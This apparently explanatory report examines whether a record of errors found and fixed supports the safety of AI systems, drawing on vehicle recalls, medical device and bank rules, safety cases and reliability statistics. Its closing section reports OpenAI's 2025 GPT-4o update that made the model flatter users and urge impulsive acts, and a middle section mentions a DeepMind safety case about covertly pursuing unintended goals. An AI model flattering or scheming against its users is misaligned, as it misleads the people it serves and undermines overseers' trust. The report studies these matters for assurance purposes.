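Tesla's repair to the power steering in its 2023 Model 3 and Model Y was easier to verify than a repair to Autopilot. Excess voltage could damage a circuit board and make the steering heavy. Tesla began sending out a software fix in October 2023 and filed a recall for 376,241 cars in February 2025. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and Basenor's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix* reports that a fall in complaints was a key reason. The fault had a known physical cause, and drivers notice heavy steering every time they park, whereas a driver who trusts Autopilot too much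 may notice nothing wrong until a crash.

Waymo has had a similar experience with its driverless taxis, which drove past stopped school buses, an error that should be easier to define. The company completed a software update in November 2025 and filed a recall in December. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to a news item that appears alongside CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*.

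These repeated violations show that the update didn't eliminate the error, because passing a school bus that has stopped for children is illegal every time. The update may still have reduced the rate of violations, as the cars had been driving for about a year since November 2025. Waymo had finished the update before it filed the recall, so the violations also show that a recall filing is weak evidence of a repair.

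Other vehicle rules include monitoring from the start. UN Regulation No. 157, which the US does not apply, covers automated lane keeping. It requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles on the road for safety problems, manage those problems with updates where necessary, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, treats data from the road as evidence in a safety case.

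### Banks: detailed guidance without a duty

US banks have long used models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. From 2011 the main guidance on errors in these models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026 and is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what happened. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 3% do, the bank would look into the difference. Ongoing monitoring shows whether new products, customers or market conditions have made the model less reliable. When results fall outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild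 the model. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. But the guidance isn't enforceable. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking.

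### Would the same rules suit general-purpose models?

The case for copying the device and vehicle rules is strong. If the X-ray company had chosen its own test after retraining, it could have released a model that missed more patients on fixed machines and called it an improvement. If NHTSA had lacked the power to investigate, the public record on Autopilot would consist largely of a 98.8% completion rate. Specifying the repair also establishes who must act, and it doesn't have to dictate the engineering method, since a change control plan lets the company propose its own. Harker (2026) similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of rules.

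The device rules, however, depend on a fixed intended use. Doctors can usually establish whether a patient had a collapsed lung, so the X-ray company can collect 1,000 known cases and run every new version on them. It can also list the groups for whom a repair must not make things worse. A general-purpose model such as Claude or ChatGPT has no fixed purpose, and people use it to write code, plan meals and ask about their medicines. Its developer can test whether a repair has stopped one kind of wrong answer but can't test everything else the model does, so there is no clear point at which it has tested enough to show that the repair causes no new harm.

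Bank regulators responded to this problem by excluding generative AI and AI agents from their 2026 guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance applies only to traditional models and other kinds of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes it for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves. Xiao (2026), in *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, describes banks racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose generative AI systems.

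The Comptroller's office took a different approach in its November 2026 framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework treats each use of a system separately and bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong. A simple program that can move money may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may write down what the system is for, what it isn't for and when someone should suspend it. For more consequential uses, the bank may also test how well it detects, contains and remedies failures. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that none of this creates a new requirement.

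This approach solves part of the problem. A regulator could require tests for the specific purpose of the hospital's history-taking chatbot, even if the general-purpose model underneath has no fixed purpose. The chatbot's provider would still depend on the model's developer, because the test results might not apply once the developer released a new version. The provider would need a contract that kept the old version available until it had tested the new one.

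Regulators would also need powers like those of the FDA and NHTSA. The EU comes closest for general-purpose models, because the AI Office can demand information, evaluate models with systemic risk and seek fines. California and New York mostly collect reports. Neither state's law lets officials demand the equivalent of Tesla's weekly mileage, such as how many conversations a chatbot had before and after a repair and how many went wrong. Without those figures, officials couldn't calculate how often the chatbot failed, just as researchers can't calculate failure rates from MAUDE reports alone.

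Legal powers don't guarantee a quick decision either. NHTSA has engineers, a test centre and the right to compel answers, and still seems not to have decided whether a 2023 update worked. AI developers may replace a model several times in that period, so a regulator as slow as NHTSA would often decide after the model was out of use. Reviewing the test in advance, as the FDA does, is faster because the regulator has done most of its work before the error appears, but it only works for errors that somebody has foreseen.

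Some of these rules could still apply to an error that nobody planned for. For the history-taking chatbot that sometimes leaves out a drug allergy, the regulator could require the provider to say, before changing anything, how it will test the repair and what result will count as success. The provider might commit to 300 repeated interviews with patients who have allergies, with no omissions. The regulator could also require it to repeat its tests on other parts of the history, such as current medicines and past operations, and then ask for new results three months later.

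This is narrower than the duty in ISO 13485, because people would have to choose which other parts of the history to test. If the new instructions made the chatbot worse at asking about pregnancy and nobody had chosen to test that, the repair would still pass. The X-ray company faces the same risk on a smaller scale. If its plan had set a pass mark only for portable images, the FDA would have allowed it to release the retrained model.

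## The case for counting correction as assurance

If a regulator required the provider of the history-taking chatbot to test every repair and retest it three months later, the provider would build up a record of errors it had found, fixed and checked. People disagree about whether such a record is a reason to trust the chatbot. The case in favour begins with the limits of testing before release.

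### Why a clean record can mislead

While 300 clean runs can rule out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence, the provider would need about 60,000 clean interviews to show a rate below 1 in 20,000 with the same confidence, and the test patients would have to resemble the real ones. Herd and Heinemann (2026) argue in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that a safety argument that holds at release may later fail, because test data are finite and developers never fully understand the setting. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which covers laboratories where AI plans the experiments, adds that incident reports and near misses reveal failures that testing missed before release.

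If some errors will survive any practical test, confidence in a system has to rest partly on how early people find those errors and whether they fix them. A company that reports no errors may not be looking for them. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that each leave out a drug allergy in 1 of every 1,000 interviews, and each chatbot conducts 10,000 interviews. The first company compares every interview with the patient's chart and finds about ten omissions. The second checks 100 interviews at random and has about a 90% chance of finding none. If it finds none, its record looks better than the first company's, but its chatbot has the same fault, and the company can't fix it because it doesn't know about it.

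*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, says that a system may have no recorded harm because people used it very little or very cautiously, didn't report everything, or were lucky. Field evidence should therefore include how much the system was used and how much of that use was monitored. The second company's zero is weak evidence once a buyer learns that it checked 1% of interviews. The paper also recommends logging near misses, repeated retries, human corrections and "unsafe successes", because these can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

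### Safety cases that change after release

A safety case places this evidence in a larger argument. For the chatbot, the main claim might be that it takes patient histories safely in one emergency department. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, would support the main one, for example that the chatbot records drug allergies and that nurses notice when it doesn't. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since used them for aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

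In those industries, a safety case covers a system from early development until people stop using it. Feakins and colleagues object that much of the work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) concentrates on the moment of deployment and presents a model as safe because its developer could not find problems with it. Aerospace engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by citing the design decisions that reduced the risk, as well as tests in which it didn't crash. Without that design history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only rubber-stamps a decision.

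Herd and Heinemann credit Denney, Pai and Habli with introducing dynamic safety cases in 2015. The idea is to keep updating the safety argument, and people's confidence in it, with data from operation. Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) similarly describes safety as a "living deployment argument", which developers keep current by learning from incidents and revalidating the system.

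A promise to update a safety case is only useful if something can trigger the update. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows for updates to safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises this but asks for more detail on when an update would be necessary. Without that detail, the company could study an incident and decide that its safety case still held.

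*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in one of the company's published cases, which argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers pointed out that developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relies on. They recommended that the case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

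### The safety performance indicators of UL 4600

UL 4600, the voluntary standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). Koopman's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that an indicator combines a measured quantity with a threshold and links both to one claim in the safety case. The measurement supports the claim until it crosses the threshold, at which point the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument.

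For the chatbot, the claim might be that it omits a known drug allergy in fewer than 1 in 10,000 interviews. The hospital would calculate the rate by comparing interviews with patients' charts. To be a safety performance indicator, a count of omissions needs a threshold that defines how many are too many.

A single failure doesn't always falsify a claim. If a developer allows for one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres driven by its car fleet, a single incident may be within that limit. Someone has to check the whole fleet's history to see whether there have been too many. Indicators can also measure warning signs, such as how often one sensor fails to detect pedestrians, so that the developer can revise its argument before a collision.

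Koopman's definition also allows measures of how well people follow procedures, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. A provider could therefore include correction in its safety case by claiming, for example, that its staff repair and retest at least 95% of confirmed omissions within two weeks. A month at 80% would falsify that claim. The argument pattern for indicators that Herd and Heinemann describe similarly includes subgoals on how people collect, analyse and respond to violations, along with further indicators that check the first set.

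### What newer proposals accept as evidence

Most work from 2025 and 2026 keeps this basic structure, but the papers differ on what should prompt a revision. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) covers automated vehicles, while *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is more general.

| Proposal | Main evidence after release | What prompts a revision or reassessment |
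|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 indicators | Measurements compared with thresholds | A violation, which falsifies the linked claim |
| *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* | Data from vehicles on the road | Indicator violations, new laws or standards, and new safety mechanisms that follow incidents |
| *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* | Monitoring for anomalies and tracking of key performance figures | A regular date, a major change or a possible risk that nobody anticipated |
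| Herd and Heinemann | Counts of satisfied and violated indicators | A fall in confidence past a level that the operator has set |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that people should be able to trace operating records to a particular version of the system. This matters for correction because a month of good results from an old version of a chatbot is weak evidence of how a new version will perform.

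Herd and Heinemann give the most detailed account of how confidence should move. They simulated a car that detects traffic cones at roadworks, and counted a violation whenever the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones in a video frame. They divided the video into windows of ten frames. For r good frames and s violations in a window, they calculate:

- belief that the indicator holds = r / (r + s + 2)
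- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With nine good frames and one violation, belief falls to 0.75 and disbelief rises from zero to 0.08. The method then combines this result with the existing confidence in the safety claim. If the window contains a violation, it then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief.

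Confidence therefore falls immediately after a violation and recovers slowly. The researchers chose this because a violation may mean that the claim is false, while ten good frames are only weak evidence that it is true. But the formula does not account for repairs. If a developer fixed the detector, confidence would recover only through further operation without violations, just as it would if the developer did nothing and the system happened to encounter easier roads.

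The method also depends on well-chosen thresholds and accurate data. The simulation had the position of every cone, but a hospital would have to find out which allergies the chatbot missed. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly cautions that its alarm score for robots does not estimate the probability of an accident or prove safety.

### The mathematics of reliability growth

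Engineers have a more direct way to test whether a system improves as people fix it. In 1964 Duane noticed a regular pattern in failures during the development of aircraft equipment. Crow later turned it into a statistical model, which the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) sets out the Crow-AMSAA model, in which the expected number of failures by time t is:

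N(t) = λt^β

Here λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. If β equals 1, failures arrive at a steady rate. They thin out if β is below 1 and become more frequent if it is above 1. The present failure rate is the slope of the curve at time t:

λβt^(β − 1) = β × N(t) / t

The present failure rate is the average rate so far multiplied by β. Suppose t counts the chatbot's interviews in thousands, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5. After 100,000 interviews, t is 100 and the expected number of failures is the square root of 100, or 10. That averages 1 failure in 10,000 interviews, but the estimated present rate is half that, or 1 in 20,000.

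| Interviews so far | Expected failures so far | Average rate so far | Present rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 25,000 | 5 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 400,000 | 20 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

This is the strongest mathematical support for counting correction as assurance. Half of the chatbot's ten failures came in the first quarter of its use, before the provider had made most of its repairs. Someone who looked only at the total would give all ten the same weight.

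Analysts have to estimate β from the times of the failures, and early failures followed by long gaps produce a low value. With only ten failures, the estimate is rough. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* works through a similar case, with ten failures in 1,500 hours of testing. The average gap between failures was 150 hours, and the estimated gap at the end of testing was 310 hours, with an 80% confidence interval from 158 to 549. An interval of the same relative width for the chatbot would put its present rate between about 1 failure in 10,000 interviews, which is hardly better than its average, and 1 in 35,000.

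The estimate also rests on several assumptions:

- **The use stays the same.** The National Academies warned in 2015 that reliability growth is specific to the conditions of use. Engineers who fix a machine's faults in the cold may find that it fails more often in the heat. A chatbot that improved with adult patients might do worse in a children's ward.
- **Improvement is gradual.** The model assumes a smooth curve and doesn't fit when repairs cause large jumps. Moving the chatbot to a new language model could cause one.
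- **Failures in separate periods are independent.** One faulty update that affects hundreds of patients in the same afternoon would break this assumption.
- **Staff count failures consistently.** If nurses stop reporting omissions, β falls even though the chatbot hasn't improved.
- **The last rate persists.** NIST's *NHPP power law* assumes that the failure rate stays constant after the improvements end.

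The Department of Defense intended the model for a single test phase during development, so applying it to a chatbot in public use goes beyond its intended purpose. The National Academies also describe retesting after each repair as part of the normal process, to confirm that the fault is gone and to look for new ones, and a low β can't replace those tests.

The forecast in the table's last row is the least secure. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Jones examined 14 sets of failure data from handbooks and a journal article. Four showed no growth in reliability, and their final failure rates were two to five times the initial ones. In some of those tests, engineers may have only measured reliability and made no repairs. Most of the other sets showed a short period of growth, with about six failures on average, followed by a roughly constant failure rate. Common faults tend to appear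 first, so engineers remove them first, and the rarer ones take longer to find. The average failure rate can keep falling after reliability stops improving, because the early failures are spread over more and more use.

### Evidence about the organisation and evidence about the system

The case for counting correction as assurance rests on two claims. The first is that a record of errors found and fixed is evidence that the organisation looks for problems and deals with them. The second is that the record is evidence that the chatbot now fails less often, which is a stronger claim and needs more data.

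Several advocates of learning from errors make only the first claim. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Jeanmarie of The Future Society, a policy organisation, argues that a company that learns from reported incidents and makes improvements "has documented evidence of due diligence". Such evidence could help the company show in court that it acted reasonably, but it doesn't establish that its product is safe. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 also mainly concerns the organisation.

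Barrett and colleagues go a little further, arguing that tests of a model cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm without assurance about the developer's processes and organisation. They cite aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where product tests are never enough on their own. In their view, evidence about the organisation must accompany evidence about the product, not replace it.

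Exponent (2026), a consultancy that sells help with corrective action, says assurance should verify that such actions work and continue to work. It suggests that they may help a system improve gradually and contribute to long-term trust but, despite its commercial interest, doesn't present a list of repairs as proof of safety.

Most claims about the system come from people who measure its performance. The Department of Defense estimates present reliability from the times of failures, under the assumptions above. Herd and Heinemann raise confidence when a system operates without violations, not when someone fixes it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* holds that operating evidence "validates safety during real-world use" by confirming that controls remain effective. *Safe-SDL* recommends tracking trends to check whether safety improves with experience. *Towards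 Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* denies that operating data can establish safety on its own.

Evidence about the organisation can still help people judge the system, especially just after a repair, when the new version has almost no record of its own. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian methods for assessing software, including work on a system that replaces an older one. The assessor starts only with beliefs that the evidence supports and draws a cautious conclusion from them. One such belief could be that the new chatbot is probably no worse than the old one, and the provider's past repairs help show how probable that is.

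Suppose the provider has retested its last 20 repairs after three months and found that 19 held. A standard rule for small samples, which Herd and Heinemann also use, adds one success and one failure to the count. It gives a probability of 20 in 22, or 91%, that the next repair will hold. For a provider that has never retested a repair, the same rule gives 50%. An assessor could reasonably ask this second provider for more tests before letting the repaired chatbot interview patients.

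This is probably the best form of the argument, because the record affects how much further evidence people need. The argument depends on the provider having retested every repair, including those it expected to fail, and on the next fault resembling earlier ones. Fixing a dropped allergy by changing the instructions may be poor evidence that the provider can fix a fault that requires retraining. The errors in the record also reached patients before they were fixed, which is why critics call this approach "fly-fix-fly".

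## The case against counting correction as assurance

In aerospace, "fly-fix-fly" means operating a system and fixing each problem as it turns up, in the hope of eventually removing every defect. In *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object to developers of self-driving cars using this practice as a safety argument, with test miles and a list of repairs presented as evidence that the car is now safe. They accept that the practice can make a system safer, especially if careful engineering has already made the system nearly perfect and the fixes barely change it.

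Koopman accepts monitoring, and the safety performance indicators he defined for UL 4600 depend on it. The disagreement is over how much credit a developer can claim after a repair.

### Each fix starts a new record

The history-taking chatbot left out ten drug allergies in 100,000 interviews. Its provider might investigate all ten, change the instructions after each one, and argue that the failures no longer count because it has fixed them. Koopman and his co-authors object that, by this reasoning, no number of failures would ever count as long as the developer could explain each one. The provider could make the same argument after 100 omissions.

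To make this argument credible, the provider would have to show that it had found and removed the root cause of nearly every failure, which is especially hard when the fix involves retraining. It would also have to show that most of the ways the chatbot can fail had already come up. Koopman and his co-authors instead expect a "heavy tail" of many failure types that are each rare. One patient might use an old brand name for penicillin, and another might mention a reaction while answering a question about surgery. Ten omissions could have ten different causes of this kind, and hundreds more could still appear.

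A fix can also introduce a new fault. A developer who relies on field experience alone to rule this out has to restart the count of that experience from zero after every fix. More generally, Koopman and colleagues think developers should not take credit for experience from before the last change that could affect safety-relevant behaviour. That rule would exclude most of the data behind a reliability growth estimate, which combines failures from many successive versions.

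Rerunning the failed cases doesn't solve the problem. Koopman and colleagues cite the "pesticide paradox" from software testing. If developers keep fixing a system until it passes a set of tests, the system is free only of the bugs those tests can find. If the provider replays the ten failed interviews and the repaired chatbot records all ten allergies, the provider still knows very little about how the chatbot will handle the next patient who describes a rash in an unusual way.

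### How many clean interviews a claim needs

The cost of resetting the count is easy to calculate. Suppose the chatbot omits a known allergy with probability p in each interview, independently of the others. The chance of n interviews in a row without an omission is (1 − p)^n. After a clean run of n interviews, the provider can reject any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies:

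(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the borderline value of p is about 3/n. If there are no failures in n independent uses, the provider can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

This is why supporting a rate below 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000 clean interviews, all of which must come after the last relevant change. If the hospitals using the chatbot conduct 5,000 interviews a week in total, this takes 12 weeks. The table shows what the provider could claim just before each update if no interview had gone wrong.

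| Time between updates | Clean interviews since the last update | Failure rate they support at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5,000 | Below 1 in 1,700 |
| 4 weeks | 20,000 | Below 1 in 6,700 |
| 12 weeks | 60,000 | Below 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 year | 260,000 | Below 1 in 87,000 |

A provider that updates weekly could go a whole year without an omission and still be unable to support a claimed omission rate below 1 in 1,700 for the version in use. If it could count all 260,000 of the year's interviews, it could claim 1 in 87,000. The dispute over whether to count interviews from earlier versions therefore changes the supportable rate about fiftyfold.

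Even a chatbot that is good enough will probably fail this test. If it omits an allergy in exactly 1 of every 20,000 interviews, it has only a 5% chance of completing 60,000 without an omission. To have an even chance of passing, it would need to be more than four times as reliable as the claim requires.

The rule also assumes that interviews are independent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 responses may contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials, since they can come from the same users, draw on the same retrieved documents or be affected by the same outage. Many of the 5,000 interviews in one week may come from the same few hospitals with similar patients.

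Even knowing when the count should restart can be hard. Zhao treats the system prompt, retrieval, filters, caching and routing as part of the version under assessment, along with the model's parameters. An update to the underlying model would therefore restart the count, even if the chatbot's provider had changed nothing. Zhao cites research that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

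### What the old version's record can add

The 3/n rule uses only the clean run, but an assessor usually knows more. For example, if the provider has added one sentence to the instructions, the new chatbot is probably a lot like last week's.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how far an old system's record can support a replacement that people think is better. In the simplest case, the assessor knows the old failure rate, p, and has confidence c that the new version is no worse. Before any new tests, the expected failure rate of the new version is at most:

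1 − (1 − p) × c

If the old chatbot failed in 1 of 20,000 interviews and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse, the formula gives just over 10%. The figure is so high because the formula assumes that a worse chatbot would fail every time. A short run of interviews without a failure is enough to rule that out. The paper also gives a bound for software that has passed n tests, and the last column below shows that bound after one week of interviews without a failure.

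| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Highest expected failure rate before new interviews | Highest expected failure rate after 5,000 clean interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 19,700 |

By comparison, the rule that adds one success and one failure to the count would give an estimate of about 1 in 5,000 after the same week. So prior knowledge can make up for much of what the provider loses by updating every week, even when the assessor uses that knowledge cautiously.

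These are expected rates, though, and a 95% limit is harder to get. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the new rate is no higher than 1 in 20,000, more clean interviews may not raise that confidence, because the new version might be only very slightly worse than the old one. The calculation also doesn't account for improvement, so even an assessor who is certain the new version is no worse can claim only the old failure rate until new experience supports a lower one.

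Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the assessor's beliefs about the old version as the starting point for the new one. This gives optimistic results even if the new version is certain to be better. Suppose the old chatbot was either excellent or terrible, and nobody knew which. A partial repair might turn a terrible chatbot into a mediocre one. The terrible version would almost certainly have failed at least once in a few thousand interviews, but the mediocre one could easily get through them without a failure.

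### Understanding the system, or guarding it

The calculation depends on where the assessor's 90% comes from. In conventional safety engineering, it comes mostly from studying how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that strong assurance requires near-complete understanding of a system, its hazards, how its design handles them, and its operating environment.

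The main example is the airliner, where catastrophic failures must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Engineers instead examine the design and the code until they have good reason to believe that few or no faults remain, and then test for a practical length of time. If they are 95% confident that there are no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely. Without that confidence, the chance of even another n hours without a failure is only about 50%.

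Bloomfield and Rushby don't think anyone has this kind of understanding of machine learning. The provider can see that the chatbot dropped an allergy and can guess why, but can't inspect billions of parameters and show that new instructions have removed the cause. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they write that relying on adjustments such as fine-tuning to reduce a model's risks "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". Their *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) adds that language models have huge numbers of individually rare defects, so repairs by fine-tuning or prompting are bound to be imperfect. These rare defects are similar to Koopman's heavy tail.

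Bloomfield and Rushby would still allow AI in a safety-critical system if the system's safety rested on something else. They treat the AI component as an untrusted black box and surround it with guards, which are simpler components that check its behaviour while it runs and step in when necessary. For example, an AI might fly an unmanned aircraft while a conventional navigation system checks that the aircraft stays within permitted airspace and takes over if it doesn't. Engineers can study that navigation system in the traditional way. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI".

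For the chatbot, a guard could be an ordinary program that compares each interview summary with the allergies in the patient's chart and adds any that are missing. This would make weekly updates much less of a problem. A week with no observed omissions supports a rate below 1 in 1,700 for the chatbot, so the guard would need to catch only 11 of every 12 omissions to bring the combined rate to 1 in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, the provider could support that catch rate by planting 36 omissions and showing that the guard caught them all. The guard stays the same when the chatbot changes, so the provider wouldn't have to repeat this test after each update.

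This arithmetic is rough because it combines two 95% limits, which leaves somewhat less than 95% confidence in the result, and assumes that the planted omissions resemble those the next version will make. The guard also can't catch the omission of an allergy that isn't in the chart. To do that, it would have to interpret what the patient said, which probably requires another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same difficulty with self-driving cars, where a guard that has to recognise pedestrians usually needs machine learning too.

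In such cases they suggest several layers of protection, including AI systems with different designs and, where possible, a conventional backup. They warn against simply multiplying the failure rates. Two models that each miss 1 allergy in 100 would both miss the same one only 1 time in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but both may misinterpret the same misspelled drug name. A nurse could add another layer by asking about allergies again, although people tend to stop checking a system that is usually right.

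Bloomfield and Rushby don't demand near-complete understanding for every use of AI, which would be excessive. They think statistically valid testing could be adequate for some systems that have a specific function and pose no immediate, frequent danger to life. A chatbot that books appointments could qualify, but one that records drug allergies is a harder case because a single omission can kill someone.

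### What suppliers would gain from credit for fixes

Giving vendors credit for corrections could also change which errors they look for. If a hospital preferred vendors with long lists of errors found and fixed, a vendor would benefit from reporting many easy errors and closing them quickly. It would have less reason to report a fault it didn't know how to fix, because that entry would stay open. It could also split one fault into several reports, or release a version with small known errors and correct them afterwards.

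The number of fixes is a poor measure of how much safer a system has become. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

There seems to be no study of how often AI suppliers manipulate correction records in this way. Reports on self-driving cars draw a similar complaint. California requires companies that test these cars to report each year how often an operator had to disengage the automatic driving. According to Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, an article by a law firm, the companies widely criticise these reports, and one founder called them "woefully inadequate". The companies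 have an interest in playing down unflattering numbers, but their criticism is reasonable, because a company could lower its count without improving the car by testing on quieter roads or telling operators to intervene later.

A hospital could make the record harder to manipulate by asking how often each fault caused a failure and how serious the result was, and by insisting on seeing open errors as well as closed ones. It could also find some errors itself by checking a random sample of interviews against patients' charts. Within that sample, the vendor would not benefit from choosing easy errors.

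### When a small change keeps the old evidence

Defenders of a correction record can reply that resetting the count to zero after every small change throws away useful evidence. Regulators already accept some arguments of this kind. Littlewood and colleagues mention the FDA's simplified route for devices "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and a French railway rule that a changed system must be at least as safe as before.

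Koopman's position partly allows for this reply. The reset applies only to changes that can affect safety-relevant behaviour, and he and his co-authors accept arguments that combine field experience with rigorous engineering analysis. But they reject assuming, without evidence, that a fix has introduced no new faults. The developer therefore has to show that the change had small effects, as well as that it altered little text or code.

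This is possible when someone can trace everything the change could affect. If the provider adds a missing brand name to the guard's list, an engineer can check which comparisons will change and keep the old evidence for the rest. The reply mostly fails after retraining or a move to a new language model, because either can alter behaviour anywhere.

New instructions fall somewhere in between. Even one extra sentence about allergies might make the chatbot spend less time on current medicines. The provider can replay stored interviews to look for such effects, but only until the new version asks a different question, because nobody knows how the patient would have answered it. A successful replay could reasonably raise an assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse, say from 50% to 90%, but the provider would still need new interviews.

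### When refusing credit discourages repair

Another reply is that suppliers will stop reporting errors if they get nothing for correcting them. There is some statistical support for this, because under a strict reset a provider can sometimes reach the required evidence sooner by leaving a known fault in place. Suppose the chatbot's first omission comes in interview 50,000. If the provider fixes the fault, the count restarts and it needs another 60,000 clean interviews to support a rate below 1 in 20,000. If it leaves the fault alone, it can allow for one failure in the calculation. It then needs about 95,000 interviews in total, which is only 45,000 more. A hospital that applied the rule mechanically would encourage its supplier not to fix a fault that endangers patients.

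Critics of counting correction as assurance still value correction. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety under plausible assumptions, even if the repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating in the meantime. They also praise commercial aviation, where the law and professional ethics call for prompt reporting and dispassionate investigation of every incident. Airlines and manufacturers report faults even though they can't count each report as evidence that the aircraft is safe.

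The reply therefore justifies treating candid vendors better. Regulators can reduce penalties for companies that report early and candidly, as GovAI suggests, and hospitals can prefer vendors that disclose their faults and retest their repairs. But the reply doesn't justify a lower estimate of the chatbot's failure rate, because rewarding a vendor for honesty doesn't change the risk to a patient with a penicillin allergy. A hospital can choose the more candid vendor and still have nurses ask about allergies until the latest version has completed enough interviews without errors.

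## Do fixes to AI systems last?

The dispute over whether correction counts as assurance depends partly on whether repairs to learned models last. The chatbot's provider could answer this question for its own product by retesting every repair after three months and publishing the results, but no large AI company seems to publish such figures. The public evidence consists mainly of accounts that companies wrote after embarrassing failures, and of experiments in which researchers changed a model's training and looked for side effects.

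### OpenAI: an update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) what had gone wrong.

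The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

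Before releasing the new version of GPT-4o, OpenAI ran it through fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the positive test results and released it.

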